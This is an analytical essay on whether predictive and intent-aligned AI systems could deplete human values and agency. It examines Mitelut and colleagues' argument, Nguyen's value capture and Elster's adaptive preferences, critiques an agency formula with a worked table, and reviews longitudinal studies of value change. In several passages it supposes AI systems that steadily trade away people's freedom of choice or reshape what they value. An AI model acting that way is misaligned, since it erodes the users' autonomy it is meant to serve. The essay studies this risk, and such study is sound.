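# Are human values flexible enough for predictive technology to deplete them, or does biology set a limit?

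## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. In most of its methods, people state what they want, choose between options or rate a system's answers, and engineers use these responses to shape the system's behaviour. This works best if people's wants stay the same while the system learns them. They may not, because wants change with a person's surroundings, which now include software that predicts people's choices and suggests the next one.

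Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, turned this doubt into an argument against intent alignment, the aim of designing AI systems to do what their users intend or would approve of. While many researchers ask how to achieve this aim, Mitelut and colleagues suppose it has been achieved and argue that people then lose agency, meaning the actual ability to choose among worthwhile goals and bring them about. The argument doesn't require the AI systems to lie, seek power or misread anyone. In their account, the systems help people choose, which makes some options more likely and others less likely, and over many rounds people have fewer options they might realistically choose.

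One of the three posted a summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, on 31 May 2023. The summary traces the problem to the usual diagram of a safe AI system. As the post draws it, no arrow leads into the box marked "human evaluation", as if nothing could influence what people judge to be good. The post redraws the diagram with loops, so that social, biological and other factors act on the evaluation. The usual diagram relies on what can be called the fixed-value assumption, that the human values an AI system learns do not change because of the system.

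The proposed remedy is to compute a person's agency over future goals separately from whatever else the AI system maximises. The post gives a formula for this and some small simulations of what happens without it. It also calls for a research programme called "agency foundations", which LessWrong's *Agency Foundations* (2023) describes as studying, among other things, how AI systems may deplete or increase human control over the world. The post concludes that AI systems without the separate computation are "guaranteed" to optimise for less human agency. *Position* (2024), the conference paper that followed, claims only that agency preservation "may" be a more robust standard than intent and "may" need separate treatment.

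### An objection and a reply

One commenter on the post liked the goal of keeping several good options open for people to choose between, but argued that protecting agency should be a small part of the general problem of learning human values, not a separate project. The commenter reasoned that wanting agency is about as clear a case of a human value as one could ask for, so an AI system that learns human values should learn to keep those options open.

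This is a good objection. If people care about running their own lives, an AI system that misses this has learned their values badly, and the obvious fix is to learn them better. The post grants part of the point, allowing that intent-aligned systems may at best build models of human values that include agency preservation. The two sides disagree about whether including that value in the model is enough.

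The reply defending the paper, in the same thread, first argues that agency needs priority, and probably a place outside standard optimisation. Suppose an AI system plans a person's evenings by adding up points for speed, price, taste and freedom of choice. A plan that gives up one point of freedom for two points of speed scores higher, so the system chooses it tonight and a similar plan tomorrow. The system counts freedom of choice each time but keeps trading it away. The post predicts that this pattern will be general, with the objectives that are easiest to satisfy crowding out the rest. This argument is compatible with human values never changing.

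The reply then claims, as an empirical matter, that human values are "quite flexible" and that biology "doesn't create hard bounds / limits on depletion". It concludes that when technologies can also predict what people will do next, approaches that depend on human intent and values "are not as safe anymore".

The objection is weaker here because even if the AI system gives agency as much weight as people do, it learned that weight from them. If people come to care less about choosing for themselves, a system that keeps learning from them will lower the weight, and it will be learning correctly. The commenter could answer that people also care about how their values change, and that a good learner would pick this up too. Perhaps it would, but that concern is also a human value, and the same influence might weaken it.

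### The argument in steps

Set out with its premises apart, the empirical part of the reply runs as follows.

1. Human values are malleable: repeated influence moves them.
2. Biology does not stop the resulting loss.
3. Predictive systems will anticipate people's choices, and the forecasts will find use.
4. Therefore, approaches to AI safety that rest on human values are less safe.

The reply is a few sentences long, and the list makes its argument slightly stronger than the original wording does. The reply mentions only predicting what people will do. A prediction can't change anyone's values unless someone acts on it, so the step about prediction has to include its use. The conclusion that value-based approaches are "not as safe anymore" means only that they are less safe than they were. It does not follow that they are unsafe, or that keeping agency outside the optimisation is safer.

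Even so, the steps do not yet establish the conclusion, because malleable values can be strengthened as well as weakened. An influence that can weaken a person's interest in music can presumably strengthen it too, and people acquire scruples and enthusiasms all the time. Depletion is a loss in the number, variety or depth of the things a person values or can choose. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that some force pushes values mostly towards loss. The post includes a candidate, the advantage that optimisation gives to whatever is easiest to satisfy, but the reply does not list it among the premises.

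A second gap is that things other than biology could prevent a loss of values. Laws might, or a good upbringing, or friends who notice that someone has stopped going out. A person could accept all of the reply's claims about biology and still expect one of these to prevent the loss.

Nora Ammann's *1. Premise one* (2023) opens a series on value change with the premise that values are malleable, and the next essay discusses which cases of value change are legitimate. This order is sensible because a good teacher and a skilled propagandist both change what people value, so knowing that values can change isn't enough to judge whether a particular change is legitimate.

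### Preference, value, drive and need

According to the post itself, terms such as "intention" and human "value" lack complete definitions. In this argument, the word "values" covers four things that need separate names, and a single dinner can illustrate all four.

A woman who has not eaten since noon opens a delivery app. Her hunger is a *drive*, a motive that the body produces and regulates, and it will fade once she has eaten. Her wish for noodles rather than curry tonight is a *preference*, a ranking of one option above another, which may be passing and narrow. A long delivery time for the noodles could reverse it in seconds.

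A diner skips the meat dishes because she thinks it wrong to have animals killed for her dinner. Her belief is a *value*, meaning a lasting, general standard by which she judges options. It rules out even meat dishes she has never heard of, and it will still do so next year.

She would also like some company, and she would be annoyed if the app simply ordered for her. Some psychologists would attribute these reactions to two innate psychological *needs*, relatedness and autonomy. Proponents hold that such needs are universal and unlearned. Unlike a value, a need does not require her endorsement, so she may pride herself on liking solitude and still be worse off for it. A satisfier is whatever meets a need in practice, and satisfiers can be rich or poor. Eating with friends and eating with a phone propped in front of her may both serve her need for company, though not equally well.

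Now suppose the app puts noodles at the top of her screen every evening for a year. Her passing preference may become a habit. Her hunger will return each day much as before. Her objection to meat may stay the same, or she may gradually stop minding if pork noodles move up the list. Her need for company may persist even as she spends time on her phone instead of with friends.

The app changed her values, in the strict sense of the word, only in the case of the pork noodles. The other cases matter too, but evidence about one does not carry over to another. An experiment that shifts people's lunch orders is evidence about preferences, and the observation that no advertisement has abolished hunger is evidence about drives, but neither establishes what would happen to her views on animals.

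### What an AI system learns when it learns values

No written list of human values covers every case, so engineers usually have a system infer them from examples. The system receives a record of human judgements, such as which dish someone ordered or which of two answers they rated higher. Training adjusts a statistical model until it predicts the recorded judgements, and it may then predict new ones. The system, or a second one trained against the model, then favours the actions that the model predicts people will rate highly. The summary similarly defines an intent-aligned system as one that maximises the expected human evaluation of its actions, given what the human intends.

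A system "learns human values" in this sense when it becomes good at predicting human judgements. It need not share the values or contain anything that corresponds neatly to honesty or kindness. Such a system is also a predictive system, meaning one that forecasts a person's choices from data and usually acts on the forecast. This is awkward for the argument, because the technology that relies on values is largely the same technology that is supposed to make relying on them less safe.

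One difficulty with learning values from examples is that different motives can produce the same choices. Four hundred orders without meat could reflect a moral objection, a dislike of the taste or a doctor's advice. These motives would lead to different choices once the app offers meat grown in a laboratory without killing an animal, but by then the system has already guessed which one applies.

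The other difficulty is deciding when the model should capture her values. Engineers can freeze it at some moment, but then the app will keep serving her old values even after she has changed her mind for good reasons. If they keep updating it instead, the app will serve her current values, including any changes the app itself has caused. The fixed-value assumption hides this choice, because the two designs would be equivalent if values never changed.

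### Three readings of "no hard limit"

A hard limit is a boundary that no amount of influence through experience can move a value past. This definition excludes surgery and genetic engineering, which might change values that no screen or conversation could. The reply does not define "hard bound", and its wording fits at least three claims.

The boldest version of the claim is that an influence with enough time and skill could change anything in a person, even hunger. In principle, this is easy to refute, because a single drive that can't be changed would disprove it.

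A more guarded claim is that biology fixes some things, but not the ones that matter. The woman with the delivery app will be hungry again tomorrow whatever appears on her screen, but a life in which she is fed, warm and rested, and decides nothing, would still satisfy her hunger. In the bleakest outcome in the post, human existence shrinks to the minimum that survival requires, which is all that biology would protect. The persistence of hunger doesn't refute this version of the claim. A critic would have to show that biology also fixes something more important, and that requires a view about what is important, which biology alone will not provide.

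Biology may instead resist change without setting a hard limit. A value or drive that has been shifted would then tend to return towards its starting point, a tendency that can be called a restoring force. The woman drifts into eating alone, begins to feel lonely, and rings a friend. Under steady enough pressure, she might never ring. The outcome depends on how strong the influence is, how fast she recovers, and how much time she has between periods of influence. Someone can agree that there is no hard limit and still think people are reasonably safe, because a strong restoring force is enough to counter a weak influence.

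*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum essay, holds that evolution determines animal behaviour, including social behaviour, just as it determines everything else in biology, and looks to evolution to explain what human values are. If this is right, values have biological roots, but it does not follow that biology limits how far they can change. Evolution can produce a creature that takes its tastes from its neighbours, and the capacity to do so would be as much a product of evolution as hunger is.

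### What kind of evidence each premise needs

Testing whether values are malleable requires studies that follow the same people over years, and experiments that assign an influence at random and check months later whether the effect has lasted. A commenter under Ammann's essay suggested that polling people at various ages would resolve whether they change their values. This would help, but a poll of different people at different ages can't separate the effects of growing older from those of belonging to an older generation, and even repeated polls of the same people don't show what caused a change. The questions must also be about values, because even many changes in everyday choices, such as what people order for lunch, wouldn't show that their values had changed.

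The premise that biology sets no limit is harder to support, because it claims that something doesn't exist. Finding no limit under mild influence is weak evidence that there would be none under strong influence. The most useful evidence comes from people who lived under heavy pressure for a long time, and from what happened to their values once the pressure stopped. A value that changed and later returned suggests a force that pulls it back, while one that never changed may suggest a fixed limit.

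Evidence of prediction must first show that a system is more accurate than a simple guess on choices it has not yet seen. If the woman orders noodles most Thursdays, guessing noodles will usually be right, but it gives nobody much power over her. Steering means changing what a person will choose, and showing it requires comparing people whose options a forecast has shaped with similar people whose options it has not. *Agency engineering*, a 2022 forerunner of the 2023 paper, claimed that manipulation of intent through the misuse of AI was already happening and would get far worse with biometric and neural data. That claim needs both kinds of evidence, as well as a baseline. Another commenter under the 2023 summary remarked that cities, capitalism, religion and mass media also deplete agency, so a study of predictive systems should show what prediction adds to these older influences.

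The conclusion depends on comparing two AI designs for a population whose values are changing, one that follows those values and one that also protects agency separately. The question is which design leaves people with more that they value and can choose. Measurement can partly answer this, but only after someone has decided which losses count.

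## What it would mean for values to be depleted

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* uses "deplete" for several kinds of loss. Its diagrams show choices dropping out of consideration one after another and people's goals becoming simpler and shallower. It also describes people losing capacities for future action. A person could suffer any of these losses without the others, and a remedy for one might not help with another.

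### Four kinds of loss

In the delivery app example, suppose that ten years later the app has stopped listing the small restaurants in the woman's town, and most of them have closed. She has *lost options*, but her values haven't changed. She still longs for the Ethiopian place on the corner and would go back as soon as it reopened.

Now suppose the restaurants are all open, but she no longer cares. She used to like cooking for friends and trying unfamiliar dishes, and now she only wants dinner to arrive quickly. Her old interests are *lost concerns*, and open restaurants aren't enough to bring them back.

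Or she may still say that she cares about good food, while in practice "good" has come to mean a rating of 4.7 stars or more, and she no longer checks the rating against her own taste. She values the same thing in a poorer form, a change that can be called *thinning*.

The most serious case is *lost capacity*, in which she can no longer come to care about new things through experience. A friend takes her to a good cooking class, and she goes willingly but doesn't come to care about cooking. The same happens with the choir and the allotment. She might recover from any of the other losses, because she could still come to care about something.

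Changes in values, satiation and commitment can all look like depletion. If a woman drops swimming and takes up chess, her values have changed, but she may have as many as before and hold them as deeply. If no food appeals to her after a large meal, she is sated, and her appetite will return by morning. If she turns down parties for a year to train for a marathon, she has made a commitment, for a reason she can state and could reconsider. Waiting is enough to distinguish satiation from a lost concern. Commitment is harder to distinguish, because a runner in training and a woman who has drifted away from her friends may spend their time in the same way.

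### When a number replaces a value

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a detailed account of thinning. He begins with John and Shelley, who joined one of his relatives on a long European holiday and wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their step target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, which, unlike steps, did not come with a score.

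He calls this value capture and defines it in three parts. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings present her with an explicit version of some value, typically simplified, standardised or turned into a number. That version then comes to dominate her reasoning in the relevant part of her life, without her modifying it.

A person can aim at a number without letting it "dominate." Someone who aims at a daily step count, but stops every few months to ask whether she feels any better for it, is using the number as a tool and can drop it when it stops helping her. In value capture, she would have no richer value by which to overrule the number.

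Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how American law schools changed after *US News & World Report* began ranking them. Before the rankings, some schools trained corporate lawyers, others trained activists, and applicants had to think about which kind of education they wanted. Afterwards, a school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most such schools gave up their missions. Nguyen distinguishes the administrators from the students. An administrator could chase the rankings to avoid ruin without changing her own values, so in the terms used here she had lost options. But according to Espeland and Sauder, most applicants seemed to care about the rank itself.

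This evidence is limited because Espeland and Sauder read online discussions among prospective students, which show only how people talk while making one anxious decision. A student who obsesses over rankings at 22 may have forgotten them by 30. Still, the discussions are evidence of a standard replacing the thought that this choice used to require.

Value capture can also change how a person applies her values without changing how she describes them, which Nguyen calls application capture. An academic may still say she cares about truth and understanding, but come to judge her articles by their citation counts. A yearly questionnaire about her values wouldn't detect the change, because her answers would stay the same. Studies that find stable values by asking people what they value therefore can't rule out thinning.

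Nguyen's objection to taking a value ready-made is that it may not fit the person who adopts it. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people find good values by living with a goal for a while, noticing whether they are absorbed or bored, and adjusting it. An institution designs its metric to count the same thing everywhere, and a person who adopts that metric unaltered skips the adjustment. Nguyen does not object to values that come from outside, since people first get most of their values from parents, teachers and friends. Nor is his objection that people haven't consented, since many buy a Fitbit precisely so that the number will push them.

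Nguyen presents this as a downside that may be worth accepting. In *Seduced By The Machine* (2023), the writer Ian Leslie says people accept it because the apps are useful and motivating, and because numbers offer certainty when people's own aims are vague. He compares the result to a founder who hires a ruthless finance director to cut costs and finds, a year later, that the director is running the company.

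Nguyen's own experience suggests that value capture can correct itself. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of moving up the difficulty scale. This made him miserable, so he began to look for elegant climbs instead, and came home happy. If captured values generally make people bored or miserable, and those feelings lead people to revise their values, then value capture should seldom last.

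### Why the correction may fail

The philosopher Dylan White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, uses another of Nguyen's ideas to explain how value capture could last after all. People's values direct their attention. A very explicit value, such as a follower count, sharply limits what seems to deserve attention, so a person has little reason to notice most of the experiences that might show her what that value leaves out. A climber who looked only at difficulty grades would miss the elegant climbs. This narrowing of attention is called value collapse, and White treats it as the result of sustained value capture.

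White's broader aim is to rebut a popular account of what is wrong with automated influence, meaning the use of AI to collect people's data and to deliver advertisements, recommendations and other prompts meant to shape what they do. On this account, such systems seize people's attention and people cannot resist. White replies that targeted advertising mostly fails. Drawing on a book by Tim Hwang, he reports that about 8 per cent of users accounted for 85 per cent of clicks on advertisements in one 2009 study, and that the share of viewers who click on a banner has fallen from 44 per cent in 1994 to under 1 per cent, a lower rate than we would expect if people were helpless.

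In White's alternative, people can still look elsewhere but no longer want to. Platforms track likes, clicks and views because these can be counted, and users begin to judge their friendships and successes by the same numbers. An advertisement can add to this even if it sells nothing, for example by teaching enough people that being "cool" means having a certain shoe. Even a weak effect on each person may change what a whole society treats as success.

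This explanation is coherent, but the evidence for its central step is thin. White cites an experiment in which Brian Anderson and colleagues taught participants, without their realising it, to associate a colour with money. When the colour later appeared during an unrelated visual search, it slowed them down. So reward can pull attention towards things that no longer matter to the task, but this effect is much narrower than a person ceasing to notice what her friendships lack. White concedes that the experiment partly conflates value with reward and that a laboratory task is not much like life online.

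If White is right, value collapse is less severe than lost capacity. The woman who judges dinner by its stars won't look for unfamiliar dishes, but she could still enjoy one that a friend gave her, and she might begin to want more. A later section covers measurements of whether real users end up with less varied tastes.

### The fox and the grapes

John and Shelley could have gone to the opera, but a different kind of loss begins when the opera closes. In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, cannot reach them, and declares them too green. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a book first published in 1983, Jon Elster (2016) uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust in this way to what they can get.

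Elster asks what this means for utilitarianism, here the view that a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. On this view, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't wrong him, because he thinks they are sour and doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

An AI system that aims at human approval has the same problem, because approval alone cannot distinguish people the system has served well from people who have given up. Suppose it removes an option that people like. At first they complain, and the system can learn from the complaints. After some months, they may decide that the option was never much good. They then stop caring about it and stop complaining, so the record shows them as content with what they have.

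A partial test of whether the fox has stopped wanting the grapes is to bring them within reach. If he eats them at once, he had lost only the option of eating them, and his contempt was a way to save face. If he walks past, something in him has changed. The test is partial because he may need to taste a grape before he wants them again.

The fox's case is limited evidence of depleted values, for two reasons. He has talked himself out of wanting these grapes, but he is still starving. Elster's concept also covers only some adjustments to circumstances. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the fox adapts unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting what he can't have, and that people also adapt in other ways. A man who deliberately decides to stop pining for someone who married years ago also adjusts his wants to the facts, but few would call his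 values depleted.

### A monk, a recovering addict and a citizen of the One State

A monk who has given up marriage, property and a career has fewer options than before, and he may care about fewer things. But he need not be like the fox, who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them. Elster opens his chapter with a remark by S.-C. Kolm that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes. Kolm writes that the fox ought to expose the illusion of desire instead. The monk can agree that marriage is a fine thing. He has given it up without telling himself that it is bad, and in many orders he tried monastic life for a year or more before making permanent vows.

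The monk is also a difficult case for Nguyen, whose short definition of value capture is adopting an outside value without adapting it. A monk who adopts a rule someone else wrote centuries ago and follows it exactly comes close to meeting that definition. Nguyen can answer that a monastic rule is rarely a simplified score and that monks spend their lives interpreting it. He can also answer that some value capture is worthwhile despite what is lost. Either way, the definition doesn't establish that the monk is worse off. The monk has lost options and perhaps concerns, but the concerns he still has may have deepened, and he can still come to care about something new.

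Addiction first narrows what a person cares about. A woman who drinks heavily may gradually stop seeing her sister, playing the piano and caring about her work. When she recovers, she gives up what she wanted most, and her other concerns return. If we counted only what she gave up, her recovery would be a loss. She may also stay out of bars for the rest of her life, giving up options to protect her ability to care about anything else.

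In Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, written in 1920 and 1921, the citizens of the One State have numbers for names, live behind glass walls, and eat, work and sleep by a common timetable. Most of them are content, so a utilitarian who looked only at their wants would find little wrong. Every schoolchild in the book knows the story of three workers whom the state excused from work for a month, as an experiment, to do whatever they liked. They hung about near their old workplace, sawing and hammering at the air for hours. On the tenth day, they joined hands and walked into the water to drown. They had far more options than before, but all they wanted was the work they had lost.

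The narrator, an engineer called D-503, shows that not everyone in the One State has lost the capacity to form values. He begins as a happy citizen, falls in love, and learns from a doctor that he has developed a soul. His capacity had only gone unused, and the state has to operate on his brain to remove it. A novel is not evidence of what drill and propaganda can do to real people, but this one illustrates the difference between an unused capacity and a lost one, and shows that people look equally content in either case.

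### Putting a number on agency

The authors of the 2023 argument wanted something that an AI system could calculate. In the summary's formula, each goal *g* that is open to a person makes some contribution *f(g)* to her agency, and her agency *F* is the total:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

After an action, a function *K* adds up the new contributions in the same way. A plain total allows a gain on one goal to hide a loss on another, so a corrected version, *K′*, multiplies each new contribution by a factor *U*:

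K′ = U₁ × f(g₁) + U₂ × f(g₂) + … + Uₖ × f(gₖ)

*U* is 1 for a goal that contributes at least as much as it did before the action, and ζ (zeta) for a goal that contributes less. According to *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, ζ can take any value, including minus infinity if no loss is acceptable.

The summary doesn't include a method for calculating *f*, so any numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a woman has three goals, cooking, friendship and music, which contribute 5 each. An AI system could leave things as they are or take one of three actions that build up her cooking and reduce the rest. The table gives the corrected score for three settings of ζ. The last two columns show alternatives that are not used in the summary.

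| New contributions | Plain total | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 0 | ζ = −1 | Total minus losses | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 (no change) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1.58 |
| 8, 4, 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 14 | 1.50 |
| 14, 1, 1 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 16, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 0 |

The plain total is 16 for all three actions, so each scores higher than no change, which the correction is meant to fix. With ζ at 0.5, the change to (14, 1, 1) scores 14 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 15, and with ζ at 0 it scores 14. But the change to (16, 0, 0) scores 16 at every setting in the table because ζ multiplies zero, so the correction applies no penalty when she loses friendship and music completely.

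The problem extends beyond this one case. The mild change to (8, 4, 4) gets the lowest score at every setting, and the destruction of two goals gets the highest. The correction applies only to what is left of a damaged goal, so when the totals are equal, the penalty shrinks as the damage grows. Setting ζ to minus infinity doesn't help. It forbids even the slightest partial loss, but the formula is undefined for a complete loss because it multiplies minus infinity by zero.

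Subtracting the amount lost from the total, instead of multiplying what remains, corrects the order of the four outcomes, as the table shows. It does not solve two other problems with the formula.

One gap is that the formula compares each round only with the round before. Once her goals have settled at (14, 1, 1), none of them is falling, so *U* returns to 1 and she scores 16 in every later round, more than the 15 she had at the start. A system that adds up its scores over many rounds would take the penalty once and get the gain in every round after that. Always comparing her goals with her original ones would close this gap, but it would also count as a loss any goal she sensibly outgrew.

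The other is that the summary finally adds agency to reward and has the system optimise the sum. (It writes this as a minimum, but the surrounding text makes sense only if the system maximises.) It calls agency a "separable, non-competing objective", but the two compete in a sum, because a large enough reward will outweigh any finite loss of agency. This is why the system that planned a person's evenings sacrificed her freedom. When the summary extends the formula to everyone whom an action affects, it also sums across people, so a great gain in one person's agency, such as a dictator's, can offset losses in everyone else's.

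### Variety, worth and commitment

Entropy, the standard measure of variety, seems a natural alternative. It describes how evenly a total is spread. Each goal's share *p* is its contribution divided by the total, and entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the goals. Three equal goals give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three goals, and a single surviving goal gives zero. Entropy therefore reflects the collapse to a single goal, which the corrected formula does not.

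Entropy also misses thinning that affects every goal equally. It depends only on each goal's share of the total, so a woman whose goals contribute 0.1 each has the same entropy as one whose goals contribute 5 each. Entropy can also fall when nothing has been lost. If the second woman falls in love with music, and it rises from 5 to 50 while cooking and friendship stay at 5, her entropy drops to about 0.82 bits. The result also depends on how somebody divides up the list, since three kinds of noodles could count as three goals.

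Counting options has a similar weakness, since forty near-identical dinners are worth less to most people than two good friends. The summary's formula avoids this in theory by weighting each goal, but the result then depends entirely on the weights. Suppose drink contributes 14 to the heavy drinker's total, and her sister and the piano contribute 1 each. Recovery takes her to (0, 7, 7), which scores 14, while carrying on drinking scores 16. A defender would point out that the full manuscript counts only goals aimed at well-being, so drink should not be on the list, and recovery then takes her from 2 to 14. That is the right answer, but it depends on someone having already decided that drink was bad for her.

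Commitment raises the hardest objection, because caring about something often consists of giving other things up. Marriage, for example, usually means giving up other romances. The formula would count the options a monk gives up as losses, and an entropy measure would also show a loss if he kept only one concern. Even if the formula is meant to judge what AI systems do, rather than vows the monk made himself, it would penalize a system that helped him find a monastery.

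In the formula, ζ can vary by goal and by person, so a designer could set it to 1 for anything a person has freely given up. Someone would then have to find out which losses were free. Asking people may not settle it, because someone who stopped wanting a thing only because they couldn't get it, like the fox with the grapes, may say they just lost interest.

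## How far values move over a lifetime and under repeated influence

People's values change over their lives even when nobody tries to change them, and any effect of predictive technology would be in addition to this. The usual method researchers use to measure these ordinary changes has a gap that matters for an argument about depletion.

### How psychologists measure values

Most of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted values into ten types. Self-direction is independent thought and action, benevolence is care for the people close to us, and universalism is care for all people and for nature. The others are stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz arranged the ten in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, so power lies across from universalism.

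*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes Schwartz's two questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms on a scale from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is easier to answer, people read short descriptions of fictitious characters, such as someone who cares a lot about being successful, and say how much each character resembles them.

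People tend to rate almost every value as important, so researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings to see which values she puts first. Suppose the woman with the delivery app rates benevolence 6, security 5 and tradition 4, and ten years later rates them 4, 3 and 2. She cares less about all three, but her adjusted scores are +1, 0 and −1 both times. A study that uses adjusted scores can therefore detect changes in the relative importance of values, but can't show that all of them have weakened.

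Unadjusted ratings can show a general decline, although they are hard to interpret. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed 3,434 adults in New Zealand for three years. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, by Smallenbroek and Stanciu, reports that ratings fell for all four of Schwartz's broad groups of values. This could be a small sign of depletion, or people may answer less emphatically when they see the same questions again. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, by Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), reports that ratings rose for two of the four groups in the same study. The two summaries may rest on different comparisons, since Milfont and colleagues also found that older people rated those two groups higher than younger people did.

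### Twelve years of the same people

A population's values can change in their average level or in how people rank relative to one another. If everyone in a town rates security one point higher after a flood, the average rises, but the people who cared most about security before the flood still care most about it. Psychologists call this high rank-order stability. If half the town moves up a point and the other half moves down a point, the average stays the same but the ranking changes. Researchers measure rank-order stability as a correlation, where 1 means the ranking is unchanged and 0 means the old ranking doesn't predict the new one.

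Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Across nine values, the average correlation between people's scores in 2008 and 2009 was 0.53, and between 2008 and 2020 it was 0.44. If real changes as large as the first year's had accumulated every year, the correlation would have been close to zero by 2020. Most of the change from one survey to the next must therefore be measurement error or temporary. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that an earlier study found a correlation of only 0.75 over six weeks, and few people change their values in that time.

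The averages moved mainly among the youngest group, the Millennials, who came to value benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security more, and stimulation and power less. Self-direction, the value on Schwartz's list that comes closest to wanting agency, rose fastest among Millennials, who had started with the lowest scores, as smartphones and recommendation feeds became part of daily life. This doesn't show that the technology was harmless, because Millennials were also growing older and there was no comparison group without phones. Still, the result fits poorly with the view that depletion is already far advanced.

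Leijen and colleagues included only people who had answered every survey, and such people may be unusually steady. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed data from 10,860 adults in the same Dutch panel and found that values kept changing until late adulthood, though more in the younger age groups. In Germany, Smallenbroek and colleagues studied 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years, and 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. In both groups, values changed up to about the age of 40. As people aged, they cared more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power.

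These people seem to be exchanging some priorities for others. *The Structure of Value Change* reports the same pattern in four longitudinal studies, in which conflicting values moved in opposite directions and compatible ones moved together. On this evidence, an ordinary life changes values without depleting them, though adjusted scores could not have shown a general loss.

Most values tend to be more stable among people who consider them important. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,875 Australians, conducted twice, two years apart. Participants repeatedly picked the most and least important values from sets of five, rather than rating each value. For self-direction in action, the correlation between the two surveys was 0.76 among people towards the top of the importance range and 0.25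 among those towards the bottom. Seventeen of the twenty values followed roughly this pattern. The clearest exceptions were the two kinds of benevolence, which were no more stable among people who considered them most important.

This suggests that if predictive technology does wear values down, it would first affect the things a person cares about only mildly. She might lose much of the variety in what she cares about before anything central to her changed. Lake and colleagues suggest that important values are stable partly because people act on them, and each action strengthens the value. If so, that stability may depend on having chances to act. A woman who values self-direction but lets an app make more and more of her choices would have fewer such chances, though the study doesn't test whether this would weaken the value.

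### Moving country and living through a lockdown

Migration is a strong test of how far values can move because it changes almost everything around a person at once. *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation* uses a large European survey to compare immigrants with people born in the country. The immigrants put more weight on conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and on achievement and power, but the two groups barely differed in openness to change. We can't tell from this kind of comparison which of these priorities the immigrants brought with them.

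Studies that begin before migrants move are rarer. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues questioned Ingrian Finns, a Finnish-speaking minority in Russia, before and after they moved to Finland. Some of their values shifted after the move, but the researchers later reported a rebound towards the original pattern about two years after migration. The group was small and had an unusual tie to its new country, so the results may not apply to migrants in general.

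Some values shifted back even faster in the first weeks of the pandemic. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a study in which Polish adults rated security and caring for others higher two weeks into the first lockdown. These increases had shrunk by the fourth week, while the lockdown was still in place, but others, including those in independent thought and humility, remained.

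*A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations* covers 25 samples of adults and reports moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. This means that people who held a value more strongly than others tended to still do so later.

### Do people change their minds for good?

A rebound looks like the effect of a restoring force. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) looked for such a force across a wide range of opinions and habits by comparing two accounts of how a person answers the same survey question year after year. In the first, which they call active updating, she adjusts her last answer in response to what has happened since, and the change lasts. In the second, she has a settled disposition, so events may push her answer up or down,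 but it then returns to her baseline.

Three surveys of the same people are enough to tell the accounts apart. If *y₁*, *y₂* and *y₃* are a person's answers, the model predicts her third answer as follows:

y₃ = α + β × [φ × y₂ + (1 − φ) × y₁]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third. The key quantity is φ (phi), the share of the prediction that comes from the more recent answer. If people update, the recent answer should make the older one irrelevant and φ should be close to 1. If they have settled dispositions, both answers are equally good measures of the same baseline, and φ should be 0.5.

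Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 measures from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels from 2006 to 2014. They found no evidence of updating for about 40 per cent of the measures. For most of the others, φ was only a little above 0.5.

In one of Kiley and Vaisey's examples, few people seem to have changed their answer for good. Of 2,259 people asked in three surveys whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all these changes were temporary, about half of these people, or 129, should have kept the new answer in the third survey by chance. In fact 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That count is probably low, since some of the 129 may also have changed for good. If everyone who changed for good kept the new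 answer, and half of the others did, about 37 people changed for good, which is still under 2 per cent of the sample.

However, small rates of change add up over a lifetime. If a random 1 per cent of people permanently changed an opinion every two years, nearly a fifth would have done so after forty years.

The six questions about gay rights were an exception. All showed updating, at a time when political leaders were publicly changing their positions. Changes in habits that other people help to maintain, such as going to church, also tended to last. So adults do change lastingly, and this seems more common when their surroundings keep supporting the new position. A recommendation feed could provide such support, although the survey had no questions about feeds.

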